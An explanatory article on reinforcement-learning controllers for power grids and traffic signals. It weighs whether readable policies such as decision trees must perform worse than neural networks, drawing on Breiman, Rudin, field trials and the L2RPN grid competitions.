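# Explainability and performance in learned controllers for power grids and traffic signals

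## How learned controllers run grids and traffic signals

A learned controller is a control program whose rule for choosing actions comes from training on data or in a simulator rather than from an engineer writing it by hand. Researchers have built such controllers for electricity grids, where they can switch power lines, adjust generators or regulate voltage, and for road junctions, where they time the traffic lights. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score better. The result is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of numbers to turn measurements into actions. These controllers often perform well in simulation, but the engineers who trained them often cannot explain why they pick one action over another. This is a concern because a bad choice could black out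 a town or jam a main road.

Engineers can respond by restricting the controller to a form that people can read, which may reduce its performance. Or they can keep the network and try to explain its decisions afterwards, though the explanations may be inaccurate. Judging either approach requires knowing what these controllers do, which other control methods they compete with, and how researchers measure their performance.

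### The control loop

A learned controller works in a loop. It observes measurements such as vehicle counts from detectors or the power flowing on each line, acts, and observes again seconds or minutes later. By then the situation has changed, partly because of weather and demand and partly because of the controller's last action. For example, a green light for one road lengthens the queue on another, and that queue is part of the next observation.

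Researchers model the loop as a Markov decision process. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of methods for reconfiguring grids, describes its parts. The state $s_t$ is a snapshot of the environment at step $t$, and the action $a_t$ is what the controller does in response. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. In practice nobody has a formula for this function, so researchers use a simulator instead. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that scores the step. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, or to a probability for each action.

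Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller for one simulated four-way junction. The state consists of the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. The controller's action is to choose which movements get green next. The reward is minus the summed delay of all vehicles on the approaches, with each vehicle's delay divided by a maximum of 300 seconds, so the best possible score is zero.

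Training aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T, \qquad V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $G$ is the discounted return of one episode, and $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected value of $G$.

The value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the sum of the rewards collected from $s$ until the episode ends at step $T$, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, averaged over everything random in the policy and the environment. Van der Sar and colleagues define the discount factor $\gamma$ as a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count relative to early ones. Kwesiga and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward a hundred decisions ahead has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. To compare trained controllers, researchers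 often report the undiscounted total instead, or a quantity that road users would recognise, such as average delay in seconds.

### Two ways to train a neural policy

Value-based methods learn how good each action is and derive the policy from that. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN). A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The network takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. During training the program occasionally picks a random action to gather data on the alternatives. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020) describe the rest of the procedure in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*. The program stores every step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and repeatedly draws small random batches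 from it. For each step drawn, it computes a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate closer to the target. For example, if the reward was −4, the best next action has an estimated value of −50, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is −53.5, so an estimate of −60 would be raised. The targets come from an older copy of the network, refreshed only at intervals, because a target that moves with every update can make learning oscillate or diverge.

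Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. Kwesiga and colleagues use the best-known of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two networks. The actor takes the state and outputs a probability for each action. The critic estimates the state's value $V(s)$ and is used only during training, to evaluate the actor's choices. It does this through the advantage, $A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is positive when a step turned out better than the critic's estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A large change can ruin a working policy, so PPO removes the incentive to make large changes. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A)$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2,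 if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.30, raising its probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective further.

Both methods produce a neural policy. The actor for the four-way junction has hidden layers of 64, 128 and 256 units. If these are fully connected, the actor has roughly 45,000 parameters for a junction with ten incoming lanes, and no single parameter corresponds to a rule that a traffic engineer could check.

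### Signal control without learning

A signal phase is a set of traffic movements that get a green light together, for example both directions of the main road going straight on. Two movements conflict if their paths cross, and no controller may give them green at the same time. Between conflicting phases come a yellow light and usually a short interval of red on all sides. (American engineers use "phase" for each single movement, number these from one to eight, and run them in pairs. Their safety rules leave eight permitted pairs, which are the eight actions open to the controller of Kwesiga and colleagues. If a minimum green time is still running, the program blocks the choices that would cut it short.)

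Conventional traffic signals vary in how much they respond to current traffic. Fixed-time control follows timetabled plans that engineers work out from past traffic counts for each time of day and day of the week. Actuated control uses detectors to extend the green while vehicles keep arriving, up to a maximum, and moves to the next phase when the stream breaks off. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, both in wide use, continuously adjust the timings of whole groups of junctions using detector data and traffic-flow models.

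Max-pressure control is a signal-control rule from the research literature and a common baseline for learned controllers. For each movement, it subtracts the queue on the road the cars would enter from the queue on the road they would leave. It adds up these differences for each phase and gives green to the phase with the largest total, or pressure. The full version weights each difference by how fast the queue can discharge. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north and the road beyond holds 2, while 15 are waiting to go east and the road beyond holds 9. With equal weights, the pressures are 10 and 6, so the northbound cars go first even though their queue is shorter, because the road ahead of them has fewer cars. The rule needs only the queue lengths around the junction, without forecasts or training, but it does not plan for the network as a whole.

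The significance of a reported gain depends largely on the baseline. Kwesiga and colleagues object that many studies compare a learned controller only with fixed-time control, although most junctions use actuated control. In simulation, their PPO policy cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement, compared with an optimised actuated controller. *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021) reports a simulated scenario in which the learned controller matched actuated control and the best fixed plan on travel time but could not beat max-pressure, a rule that can be written in one line. The comparison was not quite even, because max-pressure could vary its cycle length and was more flexible than the learned controller.

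### Four tasks on the grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the substations where local networks take over. Power spreads over all the available lines according to physical laws, so operators cannot send it from a particular plant to a particular town. When one line goes out of service, its share of the power shifts to the others. Operators monitor the grid from control rooms day and night, and they have four tasks that discussions of AI for the grid often fail to distinguish.

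Grid controllers must keep generation equal to consumption at every moment. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its nominal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Excess generation raises the frequency. Controllers correct these imbalances mainly by raising or lowering the output of generators.

Grid operators must relieve overloaded lines. Every line has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry before heat damages equipment or makes the line sag dangerously close to the ground. Line loading is the flow divided by that limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. A line can be overloaded even when total generation matches total demand, because loading depends on the route the power takes. The common remedy is redispatch, in which the operator pays one generator to produce less and another, on the far side of the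 bottleneck, to produce more. The alternative is a topology action, which changes how elements of the grid are connected. It either switches a line in or out or divides the connections inside a substation between separate conductors, so that one node of the network becomes two. Van der Sar and colleagues note that topology actions cost next to nothing and that operators underuse them. Conventional optimisation scales badly with the very large number of possible combinations, which is the main reason to use reinforcement learning here.

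Grid operators must keep voltage within a safe range everywhere on the grid. Voltage differs from place to place and depends strongly on reactive power, the part of an alternating power flow that moves back and forth without doing net work. Operators correct voltage using generator voltage settings, capacitor banks and adjustable transformers.

In an emergency they may have to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the system running. This is a last resort for when a disturbance has left too little generation or voltage is collapsing, and they may have only seconds to do it.

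A learned controller can succeed at one grid task and fail at another, so saying that it "runs the grid" means little without specifying which tasks it performs. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that adjust generators, tested on operating data from the East China Grid. Three of these agents resolved every frequency problem they met but left 68, 86 and 16 cases, respectively, in which some power flow remained too high.

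Under the N-1 rule, the grid must also stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Suppose two parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts and each carry 60. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120, a line loading of 1.2. The present state therefore already breaks the rule, and the operator has to act. Lindner (2026), in a thesis on congestion in the German grid, describes how operators pay for redispatch to keep the system secure in this sense. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts at European grid operators, lists N-1 security, voltage stability and practicality among the conditions for any switching action. A controller that keeps every line below a loading of 1 in the current state can still fall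 well short of what a control room would accept.

### Readable policies, explanations and the closed loop

An interpretable policy is simple enough for a person to read and follow, such as a short formula, a small program, or a decision tree with few branches. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced by a separate method after training. The most common type, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the decision, so an engineer might learn that the queue on the northern approach counted for most. An engineer who reads an interpretable policy is reading the rule that switches the lights. A post-hoc explanation only describes the neural network that switches them, and it may look sensible and still be wrong about the network.

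Policy distillation trains a simpler student policy to imitate a complex neural teacher. The student is an interpretable policy if it replaces the teacher at the junction, but a post-hoc explanation if the teacher stays in control and the student only illustrates what it does. Ault and colleagues object to extracting a readable policy from a finished network because an unreadable policy is in control until the extraction. They consider this unacceptable for a controller that keeps learning at a live junction, and they want its policy to be readable from the first episode.

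Fidelity, the share of cases in which a student agrees with its teacher, is the important measure when the student only explains the teacher, but it is a poor guide when the student takes over control. On a simulated grid with a decision every five minutes, a student with 99 percent fidelity departs from its teacher in about three of its 288 decisions a day. These departures are harmless where two actions are equally good, but one during a storm could overload a line. The line's flow would then move to neighbouring lines, putting the student in a situation that the teacher would never have got into and that the training examples did not include. One error can lead to others in this way, and a test on a fixed list of recorded situations cannot detect this. The student has to be tested running the system itself, so that its own actions determine what it meets next. How well it does under those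 conditions is called closed-loop performance.

Even a closed-loop test covers only the situations that the simulator supplies. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a policy trained on one pattern of journeys through the junction did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones, while a policy trained on a varied set outperformed actuated control throughout. The simulator can also differ from the real road. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested trained signal policies, without adjustment, in a second environment that differed from the first in one controlled respect at a time. Performance dropped under all four kinds of mismatch tested: in the sensors, the execution of actions, the behaviour of traffic and the objective. A delay before actions took effect reduced performance the most. Real signals often run a countdown before a requested phase begins, and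 the test imposed countdowns of 20 to 60 seconds on policies trained without any. The team also tried 18 methods of correcting for the mismatches, and in some cases every applicable method made performance worse than no correction did. Because the second environment was also a simulation, the study is better evidence of which mismatches reduce performance than of how much performance would drop on an actual street.

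### What runs live in 2026

Learned controllers have run real traffic signals on a small scale, most clearly in Britain. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company VivaCity reported that by 2021 one agent trained in simulation was making the decisions for five junctions on the border of Manchester and Salford. At one Manchester junction, the system ran from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring. The company reported, from its own early measurements, that journey times were 30 percent shorter on key routes. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-authority programme whose area hosted later pilots, counts 15 junctions in the Greater Manchester trials and puts the reduction at one Salford junction at 23 percent. In Cambridge, the system's advantage was in detecting pedestrians and cyclists. For motor traffic, it did about as well as MOVA, an established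 British method of signal control, once engineers had recalibrated MOVA, which suggests that learned controllers offer less improvement over conventional ones that are well tuned.

These were trials, and Kwesiga and colleagues (2026) still do not regard reinforcement learning as ready for signals in the field. The press reports larger numbers, but these need careful reading. People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) reports that a congestion index fell by about 19 percent with AI-equipped signals at 19 Beijing junctions, but "AI" signals may use camera detection or ordinary optimisation rather than a learned policy. Variable speed limits provide a firmer example. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a policy trained in simulation in charge of 67 speed-limit controllers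 along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, with added safeguards to keep the posted limits within the highway authorities' rules.

There is much less evidence of live control on grids. Voltage control has come closest. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power, a Chinese utility. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and computed an action in under 20 milliseconds. The evidence that it worked comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which do not establish that its commands reached any equipment without an operator in between. Four years later, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still called real-world use underexplored in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World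 Power Systems*, a study with the New England grid operator.

Frequency control has advanced as far as the tests on East China data, while learned topology control is still mainly limited to simulated grids. Existing methods struggled with the long horizons and hard physical limits of realistic grid tasks in *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers built with French, British and German grid operators. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT that recommends switching actions but leaves the decision to the human operator. Load shedding by a learned policy also appears to be confined to simulation.

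*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) attributes the slow progress to safety problems. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is an average, so a policy can score very well and still do something catastrophic in a rare disturbance. The paper proposes a fixed layer of checks between the policy and the grid that tests each action and filters out the unsafe ones.

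## The claim that interpretability costs accuracy

Many engineers assume that a model people can understand must perform worse than one they cannot. The best-known illustration of this assumption is a chart from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. David Gunning, who managed the explainable AI programme that DARPA began in 2017, presented the chart at a conference in 2016, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*. The vertical axis is accuracy and the horizontal axis is explainability. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is at the top left, as the most accurate and least explainable method. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, are at the bottom right. The other methods lie between them, so accuracy appears to fall steadily as explainability rises.

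DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability is not based on measurements. In the slides the agency showed to prospective contractors, the explainability axis is labeled "notional". Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), states that accuracy and explainability are in tension and that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable, but it cites no study for this. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the chart's best-known critic, objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that neither axis has a scale and that the chart resembles the result of an experiment nobody ran. She also asked which algorithms such an experiment would compare, since testing a decision-tree method from 1984 against a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair.

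DARPA's chart was a sketch of what the programme hoped to change. The same slide has a second set of points for future techniques that would be easier to explain and still perform well, and Turek's later slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, date the plotted methods to "circa 2016". The chart was reasonable as an informed opinion about image recognition at that time. But the claim later broadened, as the vertical axis changed from "prediction accuracy" in the slides for contractors to "learning performance" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019). The wider term also covers controllers, and the programme funded work on them, but the chart does not include reinforcement learning.

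### Breiman's case for opaque models

The argument for a trade-off is older than the chart, and its classic version did include data. The statistician Leo Breiman, who had helped invent a standard method for growing decision trees, described two cultures in his field (Breiman 2001). Statisticians in the first assume a formula for how nature produced the data, often a weighted sum of the inputs, and estimate its coefficients. Those in the second treat nature as a black box and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman sided with the second group because a formula can pass the usual statistical checks and still predict badly.

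Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He had seen the appeal of a readable model in the 1970s, when he built a tree to explain delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One of its tests singled out a district with long delays, and he overheard a judge say he had always known the people there were dragging their feet.

The B came from a comparison with random forests, his own invention. A random forest consists of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness in its construction, which vote on the answer. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets. For the five smaller ones, he held back a random tenth of the cases, trained both methods on the rest, measured their errors on the held-back cases, and averaged over 100 repetitions. The larger ones came with separate test sets. Five of the ten results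 show the range:

| Data set | Error of a single tree (%) | Error of a random forest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |

Breiman found that a random forest predicted more accurately than a single decision tree on all ten data sets in his comparison, but he gave it an F for interpretability because nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better, and advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

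In the same paper, Breiman described the Rashomon effect, in which very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named it after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. A researcher looking for the best formula that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and usually many of them come within 1 percent of the best fit. Each implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with roughly equal test error. He took this as a warning against reading any one fitted model as a description of nature.

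### The argument from Rashomon sets

Rudin uses the same effect to argue against the Occam dilemma. She does not claim that a simple model is always as good. Her claim is that a trade-off is not inevitable, and that it is often absent when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age, income or number of past faults. Her explanation uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable. If $L(f)$ is the error rate of model $f$, $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, then

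$$R_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

If the lowest error is 10 percent and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of at most 11 percent.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large set of models that are all about as accurate as the best one should include simple models. If the set is large enough to contain a complicated curve and all the curves that differ from it only slightly, some of these neighbours will be smoother than the original, and one may belong to a simpler family, such as polynomials of lower degree. Noise, meaning variation in the outcome that the inputs do not account for, makes such large sets more likely. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models tend to fit accidents of the training data and do poorly on new cases.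 Researchers respond by restricting themselves to simpler families, where a larger share of models perform about equally well.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove a version of this result, but it depends on assumptions about how well the simpler family approximates the larger one. Having many good models is not enough to guarantee an interpretable one. Breiman's 32 solutions were all neural networks, and finding more networks would not have made any of them readable. Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge that proving a Rashomon set contains an interpretable model is hard in practice, and that finding the model can be harder still.

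Rudin also limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its correct label doesn't depend on chance, and large neural networks far outperform simpler methods in image recognition and language. Breiman's figures partly fit this distinction. The forest gained little on diabetes, where two patients with the same measurements can have different diagnoses, and a lot on letters and digits. The breast cancer results fit less well, since the forest halved the error there too.

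Control problems are only partly noisy. Power flows respond to a switching action with almost no randomness, but whether the action was good also depends on wind and demand over the next few hours, which vary widely. So we cannot tell from the noise condition whether a simple grid controller is likely to exist.

The argument is also harder to apply to controllers. If two models that predict disease differ on 1 percent of patients, their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point. Two policies that rarely differ can still earn very different returns, because one different action can lead to others, as it can for a distilled student. The argument therefore requires a simple policy to earn nearly the same return as an excellent one, not just to pick similar actions.

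*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) looks for the Rashomon effect in trained policies. It uses a stricter definition than Breiman's, under which two policies must visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in which inputs they rely on. The researchers found such policies in their experiments, and groups of them coped better than single policies when conditions changed. Two controllers that behave identically can therefore have different feature attributions, which matters for post-hoc explanation. The study does not show that a readable policy performs as well as a network, because the researchers selected the policies for identical behaviour and did not compare simple ones with complex ones.

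### Tests on real data

Rudin (2025) reports that for most noisy problems with tabular data, very small models do about as well as complicated ones, and that recent experiments on credit data also show no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In a 2018 contest, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, invited entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that added up separate contributions from the inputs. According to Rudin, the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and her team's entry won a prize from FICO.

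Rudin's most striking example is from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, uses more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. But as Rudin notes, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and experts designed it without machine learning. The comparison is therefore a good argument against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy a readable model loses relative to the best trained network.

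Rudin came to favor interpretable models through work on an electricity grid. From 2007 she led a team that predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions. Correcting these mistakes improved the predictions considerably more than changing the algorithm did. Comparing algorithms on a fixed data set cannot measure this benefit. However, the task was to rank manholes for inspection, which is much easier to do with a simple model than operating the grid.

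In other cases, the interpretable model was less accurate. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built two models for an insurance company, a neural network and a set of readable rules. Nautilus reports that the rules were less accurate but the company chose them anyway. At the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a team compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications, and neural networks were the most accurate. But when doctors read the rules produced by another method, they found one that would send asthma patients home. The hospital routinely put these patients in intensive care, where they did so well that asthma appeared protective in the records. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who described the case, concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern.

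In the pneumonia case, the networks were more accurate, but on records shaped by the hospital's old rule. A model that replaced the rule would have changed which patients received intensive care, making its predictions wrong. An engineer who trains a controller on recorded operations faces the same problem, because the recordings show what happened under the previous operator's decisions.

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Much of the evidence for this view comes from her and her collaborators, and nearly all of it concerns predictions from tables with a moderate number of meaningful columns. Queue lengths at a single junction fit that description much better than measurements of a national grid, where the effect of one line depends on the state of many others.

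In reinforcement learning, simple controllers have sometimes matched or beaten neural ones. The max-pressure rule outperformed a learned signal controller in one simulated scenario, and a decision tree distilled from a neural network outperformed that network on a simulated grid. Such comparisons reflect both what a kind of policy can achieve and how well it was trained, so they do not establish that interpretability leaves performance unchanged or improves it in these tasks.

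### The performance gap in a controller

For a controller, the relevant quantity is the return. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the best possible policy of any kind, and $J_I^*$ that of the best possible interpretable policy. The gap in principle is $J^* - J_I^*$. It is never negative, because interpretable policies are a subset of all policies, but it can be zero if one of the best policies is interpretable.

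This reasoning requires both kinds of policy to have the same observations and actions. If the readable rule uses data on queues beyond the junction that the network does not receive, the rule is outside the set of policies the network's designers were choosing from, and it may perform better because of the extra information. Max-pressure had a similar advantage because it could vary its cycle length.

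Nobody gets to compare the best possible policies, only the ones that training produced. Let $s_N$ be the network's training shortfall, the difference between $J^*$ and the return the trained network achieves, and let $s_I$ be the interpretable policy's shortfall from $J_I^*$. Then

$$\underbrace{(J^* - s_N) - (J_I^* - s_I)}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{(J^* - J_I^*)}_{\text{gap in principle}} + s_I - s_N .$$

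Suppose the best possible policy for a junction scores 100 and the best possible small tree scores 97, a gap of 3. The trained network scores 90, which is 10 below the best policy, and the trained tree scores 93, which is 4 below the best tree. The network's lead over the tree is therefore 3 + 4 − 10 = −3. The trained tree beats the network, even though the best small tree is worse than the best policy, because training got closer to the best tree than to the best policy.

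The observed gap can also overstate the performance lost to readability. If training had produced a network that scored 99 and a tree that scored 85, the gap would be 14 points, and an engineer might conclude that readability greatly reduces performance at this junction. Only 3 of those points would come from restricting the controller to small trees. Another 12 would come from training that failed to find the best small tree, and the network's own shortfall of 1 point would reduce the total to 14.

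Breiman's comparison of trees and forests has this second problem. His method, CART, builds a tree by choosing one test at a time and then prunes it by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree of a given size. Rudin argues that he mistook the limits of CART for the limits of decision trees. Newer algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets, which was beyond the computers of 1984. She makes the general point in her earlier paper that when an algorithm does not optimise fully, researchers cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the algorithm or from the restriction on the model. The problem is worse for controllers, because the training algorithm has no list of correct answers to check a tree against.

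Although $J^*$ and $J_I^*$ are usually unknown, an engineer can sometimes calculate an upper bound on the gap in principle. The trained tree scores 93, so the best tree scores at least 93. If a calculation with perfect knowledge of future traffic shows that no policy could score above 104, the gap in principle is at most 11. This bound is loose, and training a better tree or calculating a lower ceiling would tighten it, but improving the network would not. These scores are averages over a limited number of simulated episodes and training runs, so a difference of 3 points means little if repeated runs of the same method differ by 5.

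Which gap matters depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between the two finished controllers should use the observed gap, and in the first example should install the tree. A research funder deciding whether readable controllers are worth pursuing needs to know the gap in principle. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least reveal the observed gap, but a company could still make the black box look necessary by putting little effort into the interpretable version.

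### Measuring interpretability

Each of these gaps has a definite value only once someone specifies which policies count as interpretable. Specifying "decision trees" is not enough. If the controller can meet only a finite number of situations, a tree with one leaf (an end point that names an action) for each situation can reproduce any fixed policy exactly, so the gap is zero in principle. But such a tree might have millions of leaves, and no one could read it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, accordingly limit their claim that people can understand how trees make predictions to small trees.

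The usual solution is to count parts, such as the leaves of a tree, the rules in a list or the terms in a formula. Rudin builds the count into the training objective, which for a model $f$ and $n$ training cases is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(\text{number of cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f).$$

$\lambda$ is the penalty for each additional part of the model. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a leaf only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. For a controller, return would replace error.

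The size limit then determines the gap. Continuing the example, suppose the best possible tree with 8 leaves scores 85, the best with 32 leaves scores 97, and the best with 5,000 scores 100. The gap in principle is 15, 3 or 0, depending on how large a tree the engineer considers readable. A finding of no loss from interpretability therefore means very little unless the paper also gives the size of the policy.

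Different counts can also rank the same policies differently. Two trees with 16 leaves each can take different amounts of work to follow. One may be evenly branched, so that every decision takes four tests, while the other may be a long chain in which some decisions take 15. A formula that scores each signal phase by a weighted sum of ten queues takes more arithmetic than either tree. But the effect of two more cars on the northern approach is easier to see in the formula, because they add twice that queue's weight to the score. With a tree, the engineer has to check whether the extra cars change the result of any test along the way.

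A measure of a controller's complexity should also include how its inputs are computed. A decision tree with three tests on queue lengths is easy to read. If the tests instead use quantities that a neural network computes from camera images, the tree is just as short, but most of the decision happens in the network.

Interpretability could also be measured by showing operators a policy and a set of measurements, then recording how quickly and how accurately they predict the action. Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation's effectiveness has to be judged by how it helps its users, which requires experiments with people, and their evaluation scheme includes asking users what the system will do next. A time limit is also closer to what a control room needs than a limit on the number of leaves in a decision tree, because the operator may have only minutes. But the result depends on who takes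 the test, and it can reflect familiarity with a controller rather than understanding of it. Operators who have watched an opaque controller for years may predict most of its actions correctly without knowing how it will behave in a kind of storm it has never operated in.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure interpretability. According to Nautilus, when a panel at a 2016 machine-learning workshop tried to define the term, each panellist gave a different answer. They agreed that an interpretable model has to be simple, but not on whether the simplest model is the one with the fewest inputs, the one that makes the sharpest distinctions, or the smallest program.

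Part of the dispute between Breiman and Rudin is over which models count as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman meant only linear formulas and CART trees. She also includes trees that an algorithm has optimised, and additive models, in which each input contributes through its own curve. In a linear formula, the predicted risk that a released prisoner will reoffend can only rise or fall steadily with age, whereas a curve can fall and then level off, as she expects the real risk to do. A traffic signal might extend a green light for three to eight approaching cars, but not for fewer, which do not justify the wait, or for more, which could not all get through in time. A tree with three leaves can express this rule, but a linear formula in the number of cars cannot, because it can switch its decision at only one point.

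## Why the agents of the power-network competitions are hard to explain

Controllers that switch parts of a power grid are not simple by any of these measures, and a series of public competitions has left a detailed record of how they work. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning for grid operation. Entrants submit a program, called an agent, and the organisers test it on a simulated grid. Agents also have to train in simulation because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, they cannot learn by trial and error on the physical network. Since 2020 the competitions have used RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op.

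### The task and the score

Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the flows, production, consumption and current connections. It then acts or does nothing, and the simulator calculates the new flows. Van der Sar and colleagues list the default rules. A line disconnects automatically if its loading stays above 1 for more than three steps in a row, and immediately if it exceeds 1.5. Other lines may then overload and disconnect in turn. The episode ends when any customer or generator loses its connection. The agent can change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same one again. The simulator handles voltage and the balance of generation and demand, so the agent's task is to relieve overloaded lines.

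The competition grids have grown. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the 2019 grid had 20 lines and 5 generators, while a 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators. The largest has 118 substations and 186 lines.

The late-2020 round is the best documented. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its two tracks. In the robustness track, on 36 substations, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, on 118 substations, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional power that they had not seen in training. Each agent ran the grid for 24 separate weeks. For each week, an immediate blackout scored −100, doing as well as an agent that never acts scored 0, and getting through the week scored 80. Agents could earn up to 20 more points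 by reducing operating costs, but none earned any.

### How the winning agents choose an action

The agents that won in 2020 combined a neural network with hand-written rules and a simulator. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, won both tracks with an agent that makes decisions in several stages.

Before training, Baidu's team used simple expert systems to cut more than 60,000 possible actions to at most 1,000. During operation, a rule keeps the agent idle until a line's loading crosses a threshold close to its limit. Van der Sar and colleagues found such a threshold in nearly every agent they surveyed, at line loadings between 0.6 and 1.0. When a line crosses the threshold, the neural network gives each remaining action a probability. The program simulates each of the most probable actions one step ahead and carries out the one that leaves the lowest maximum line loading. Other rules reconnect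 lines as soon as possible and return the grid to its standard layout when it is calm.

The scores of Huawei's agent, which came second in the robustness track, show how much each stage of training contributed. Its designers ran a program that simulated every action and picked the one with the best immediate result, and they kept the 208 actions it picked. An expert agent choosing from a list of this kind scored about 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate the expert scored 40. Further training with PPO raised the network's score to nearly 50, which the organisers attribute to better planning over several steps.

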